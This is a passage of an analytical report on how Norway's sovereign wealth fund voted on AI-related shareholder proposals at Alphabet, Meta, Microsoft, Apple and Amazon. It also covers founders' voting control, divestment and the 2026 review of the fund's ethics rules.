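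The example of an overly prescriptive request is probably the June 2024 proposal to make Alphabet's audit committee charter cover AI. *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025) prints the fund's objection under a different Alphabet proposal, on advertising. But the paper's table of votes shows that the fund supported the advertising proposal, and several other investors' comments printed under that proposal plainly describe the charter amendment.

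### The voting record on AI

Stewart and Meng compared how 35 asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals at American companies between December 2023 and February 2025. The fund supported nine of the proposals, or 60%. The 15 European managers supported 77% on average, and the 20 American managers 30%. BlackRock supported one proposal, and Vanguard and State Street supported none. The fund was therefore one of the European managers more reluctant to oppose boards on AI, but it was much more willing to do so than the largest American managers.

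The next table groups 18 of the fund's AI votes at the five large technology companies, from December 2023 to June 2026.

| Subject of the request | Fund voted for | Fund voted against |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated misinformation | Microsoft 2023 and 2024, Meta 2024, Alphabet 2024 and 2026 | |
| Human rights effects of AI-driven advertising | Alphabet 2024, Meta 2024 | |
| Use of AI and ethical guidelines | Apple 2024 | |
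| Data protection in AI chatbots | Meta 2026 | |
| Board oversight of AI | | Alphabet 2024 and 2026, Amazon 2024 and 2025 |
| Data used to develop AI | | Microsoft 2024, Apple 2025, Amazon 2025, Meta 2026, Alphabet 2026 |

The fund supported every request about how AI products affect users and the public, but opposed every request about board oversight and training data.

Six of these votes show the fund's stated reasons and how much support each proposal won. The support figures come from Stewart and Meng, except the figure for Meta, which comes from Universal Asset Owners (2026).

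| Meeting | Request | Fund's vote and reason | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | For: disclosure falls short | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI and human rights | Against: no significant gaps | 10% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For: disclosure falls short | 19% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI data sourcing | Against: no significant gaps | 36% |
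| Apple, February 2025 | Report on ethical use of data for AI | Against: no significant gaps | 12% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | For: disclosure falls short | About 27% |

These reasons are shortened versions of standard sentences that the fund reuses. For example, when NBIM backed the first misinformation proposal at Microsoft, it gave the same paragraph of explanation that it used for a tax reporting proposal at the same meeting. The paragraph does not identify what the fund found missing from Microsoft's disclosure.

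The fund's support for AI transparency at Apple drew more attention. In a February 2024 shareholder proposal, the AFL-CIO, an American trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. According to Today in the Markets, the fund and the asset manager Legal & General, both among Apple's ten largest shareholders, announced their support before the meeting. The proposal failed with 38% of the vote. An investor at abrdn, which also voted for it, called this a "notable level of support" in ESG Investor (2024).

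The votes on board oversight are more surprising, since Smith Ihenacho said the fund spends more time on this topic with large technology companies. Three of the four proposals would have created a committee or changed a committee's charter, which the fund may see as matters for the board to decide. But in 2025, shareholders asked Amazon only for an outside assessment of how its board oversees the human rights risks of AI. NBIM opposed that too, again because it saw no significant gaps, and gave the same reason at Alphabet in 2026. The fund apparently considers AI oversight at both companies adequate, or at least not bad enough to justify a vote against the board. Its annual reports disclose less than this about its opinion of any AI developer.

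The fund's record on outside checks of AI is mixed. In 2024 it backed independent assessments of the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising at Alphabet and Meta, and in 2026 it backed an independent assessment of Alphabet's work against AI misinformation. Backing these assessments is the closest the fund has come to publicly pressing a named company for the independent verification it called for in its 2023 view.

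NBIM has been less supportive of proposals on two related subjects. At Meta's 2026 meeting, it opposed a request for a report on tying executives' pay to child safety, although children online was one of its priorities in 2023. It published no reason, but it generally wants simple pay packages of salary and long-held shares. Amazon's 2026 ballot had no proposal on AI governance, and NBIM opposed the proposal on how data centres affect the company's climate commitments.

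### Lower support in 2025

IPE (2026) reported that the fund supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024. The fund also had fewer to vote on, 316 compared with 472, but its rate of support still fell from about 34% to 23%.

Norges Bank Investment Management attributes this to a decline in the quality of the proposals, many of which seemed "misdirected or lacking materiality". Some evidence supports this explanation. Five proponents filed more than a third of the sustainability proposals in the first half of 2025, and some companies faced one proposal to strengthen a policy and another to scrap it. But the fund itself judges the proposals' quality. Support among investors generally was also at a historic low, so the fund may have become more cautious along with other investors.

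The fund voted against all three AI proposals in the table for 2025, two of which were about data. In 2026 it supported AI proposals again, at Meta and Alphabet.

### A proposal at Alphabet, from request to result

In 2026 a coalition of more than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, asked Alphabet to report on how governments might misuse its cloud and AI products (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). The investors wanted to know whether gaps in governance could let Google's products facilitate surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting, and what Alphabet could do about it. They cited Project Nimbus, Alphabet's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. They had become more worried in 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to pursue weapons and certain surveillance technologies.

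Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal, arguing that the company already had a "robust, multi-layered framework" for privacy and security and that its disclosures were sufficient. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser, opposed it because they thought it singled out Israel.

Before Alphabet's meeting, the fund announced that it would support the proposal, which was listed on the ballot as "Report on Customer Data Privacy Risks". NBIM gave its standard reason, inadequate disclosure, and did not mention Israel or military use. Its backing mattered to the coalition, whose members together held about 2.2 billion dollars of Alphabet shares, less than a twentieth of the fund's holding. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin told Nolan that the fund's support showed this was more than "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet".

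Alphabet's shareholders rejected the proposal on 5 June, along with the nine other shareholder proposals. The investors had expected to lose but hoped the pressure would still lead to a review.

The fund was less consistent on military uses of technology at Microsoft. In December 2025, some shareholders asked Microsoft to assess its human rights due diligence after reports that the Israeli military had used its products for mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, reported that the fund voted against the proposal. At the same meeting, the fund supported a report on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns, according to Fouche and Adomaitis of Reuters. Yet in May 2026 it backed a request for a report on human rights due diligence at Meta. It may have thought Microsoft's due diligence was better than Meta's. ThePrint reported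 that the fund also supported all three shareholder proposals at Palantir, which sells AI and military technology.

### Founders' extra votes

The Alphabet proposal could not have passed without the founders' support. Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each, which gives insiders 58.9% of the votes with only 6.9% of the shares. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of the votes. If all Class B holders vote against a proposal, it can win at most about 35% of the votes cast at a turnout like 2026's, even if every other shareholder who votes supports it.

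Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 61% of the votes at Meta. The fund holds 1.2% of the company's shares but only 0.5% of its votes, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann's reappointment* (2026). Total support for a proposal is therefore a poor measure of what outside investors think. The 2024 proposal on AI misinformation won 17% of all votes but 54% of those cast by independent shareholders. If the 2026 chatbot proposal really won 27% and Zuckerberg opposed it, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

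A company can also do nothing more easily when a shareholder proposal fails. In 2024 the fund supported a proposal for a human rights assessment of Alphabet's AI-driven advertising, which won 19% of all votes and 48% of independent votes. A year later investors were still asking for the assessment, as Schelde (2025) told the meeting on behalf of a Danish pension fund in *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*.

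In 2026 the fund voted for equal voting rights at both companies. It argues that votes should be proportionate to an owner's economic stake and that any exception should be temporary. But the founders can vote down that change too. Founders can't block votes this way at Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, so the fund's votes on AI are more likely to affect the outcome there.

### Publishing votes five days early

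The fund publishes its votes early, with a short reason whenever it opposes the board, so other investors have time to follow it. Preliminary research found an average rise of 3 percentage points in votes against a proposal, twice the fund's own average stake of 1.5%. The fund is working with researchers in Lausanne to measure how early publication affects votes and, eventually, companies' decisions.

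The effect is probably smaller at Alphabet and Meta, where most votes belong to people who will not follow the fund against their own boards. It may also differ for AI proposals, because about 98% of the items the fund votes on come from boards. The average therefore mostly reflects the fund's opposition to management's plans, while on AI the fund would be trying to raise support for a shareholder's request.

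The fund is ambivalent about this influence. Its voting pages carry a disclaimer that they are "not intended to influence the vote of other shareholders". But in the 2025 annual report, Smith Ihenacho writes that "others take notice" when the fund publishes its decisions, and that this extends its impact beyond its stake.

### Voting against directors and filing proposals

When talks have produced too little, the fund can escalate by voting against individual directors. In 2025 it voted against at least one director at 35 companies because of sustainability risks, which were environmental at 28 companies and social at seven. The fund does not break down the social cases further, and it is not known to have opposed a director over AI.

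The fund has opposed directors at large technology companies for reasons other than AI. It voted against Satya Nadella at Microsoft in 2023 and 2024 because he was both chair and chief executive, and withheld its vote from John Elkann at Meta in 2026 because of his attendance and other commitments. At the 2026 Meta and Alphabet meetings, it supported Mark Zuckerberg and every Alphabet director, while voting for AI proposals that the two boards opposed. If the fund wanted to show serious dissatisfaction with how either board handles AI, it could start by voting against directors, although the founders' votes would still keep them in office.

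The fund could also file its own AI proposal and word it to avoid being too prescriptive, which is its usual complaint about proposals. There is no sign that it has done so, and IPE's *NBIM backs away from filing shareholder requests, according to AGM data* (2025) suggests that it is filing fewer proposals in general. American rules may also constrain it. The fund says it will not apply its voting policies where this would count as trying to influence control of a company with shares registered in the US.

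### Selling shares

In 2025 the fund sold, or decided not to buy, shares in 58 companies because of sustainability risks. Nineteen of these decisions concerned human rights and five concerned consumer interests, the topic under which the fund's expectations cover AI. The fund does not report any sale over AI governance.

These are financial decisions, and the fund can reverse them if a company improves. It has made 633 since 2012 and reversed 39. The divestments have added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to its equity returns, which suggests that most of the holdings were small. Selling Alphabet or Microsoft would be a far larger deviation from the benchmark, and the fund's limits on such deviations leave little room for it. The companies presumably know this, so a threat to sell would not be very credible.

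### Exclusion on ethical grounds

Exclusion is meant to keep the fund out of unacceptable activities, whatever the effect on returns. Under the old rules, the independent Council on Ethics recommended exclusions and Norges Bank's Executive Board decided whether to adopt them. The bank announced ten exclusions in 2025. The government suspended new ones that November, pending a review. Under the temporary rules, the bank may reverse earlier exclusions but not add any. The council still monitors companies and can suggest companies for the bank to engage with.

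The war in Gaza connects this dispute to the fund's technology holdings. In 2025, the fund's investments in Israeli companies caused a political row in Norway, and its sale of Caterpillar shares led to a backlash. The Microsoft and Alphabet proposals raised a similar concern about the Israeli state's use of the two companies' products. Poor AI governance alone would probably not meet a standard meant for serious ethical breaches, but supplying AI that contributed to abuses in war might.

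The review committee led by former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026 (Norwegian government, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2026). The committee wants Norges Bank to try to influence a company first when the council finds a risk of serious ethical breaches, with exclusion still possible if that fails. The council would still assess the risk, but the bank would decide what to do about it without a recommendation from the council.

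According to NHH Bulletin's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the committee wanted to balance the fund's duty to support Norwegians' welfare with its duty to avoid unacceptable investments. The review took place partly because the fund had become much larger and more important to the country, and the geopolitical situation had become more difficult. If parliament and the government accept the proposal, the people who talk to technology companies would have exclusion as a possible next step, but the institution responsible for returns would also decide whether to give up a profitable holding.

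Most of the criticism concerned another proposal, to let the fund invest in some nuclear weapons producers from allied countries. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that a Green Party politician called it "completely crazy" and the Liberals found it "enormously problematic". Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left, said the proposal showed that pausing the ethics council had been a mistake. The Progress Party welcomed giving the bank more say, and the Conservatives called the report a good starting point.

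No decision had followed by mid-October. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go through a consultation before the government made its own proposal. His minority government needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget.
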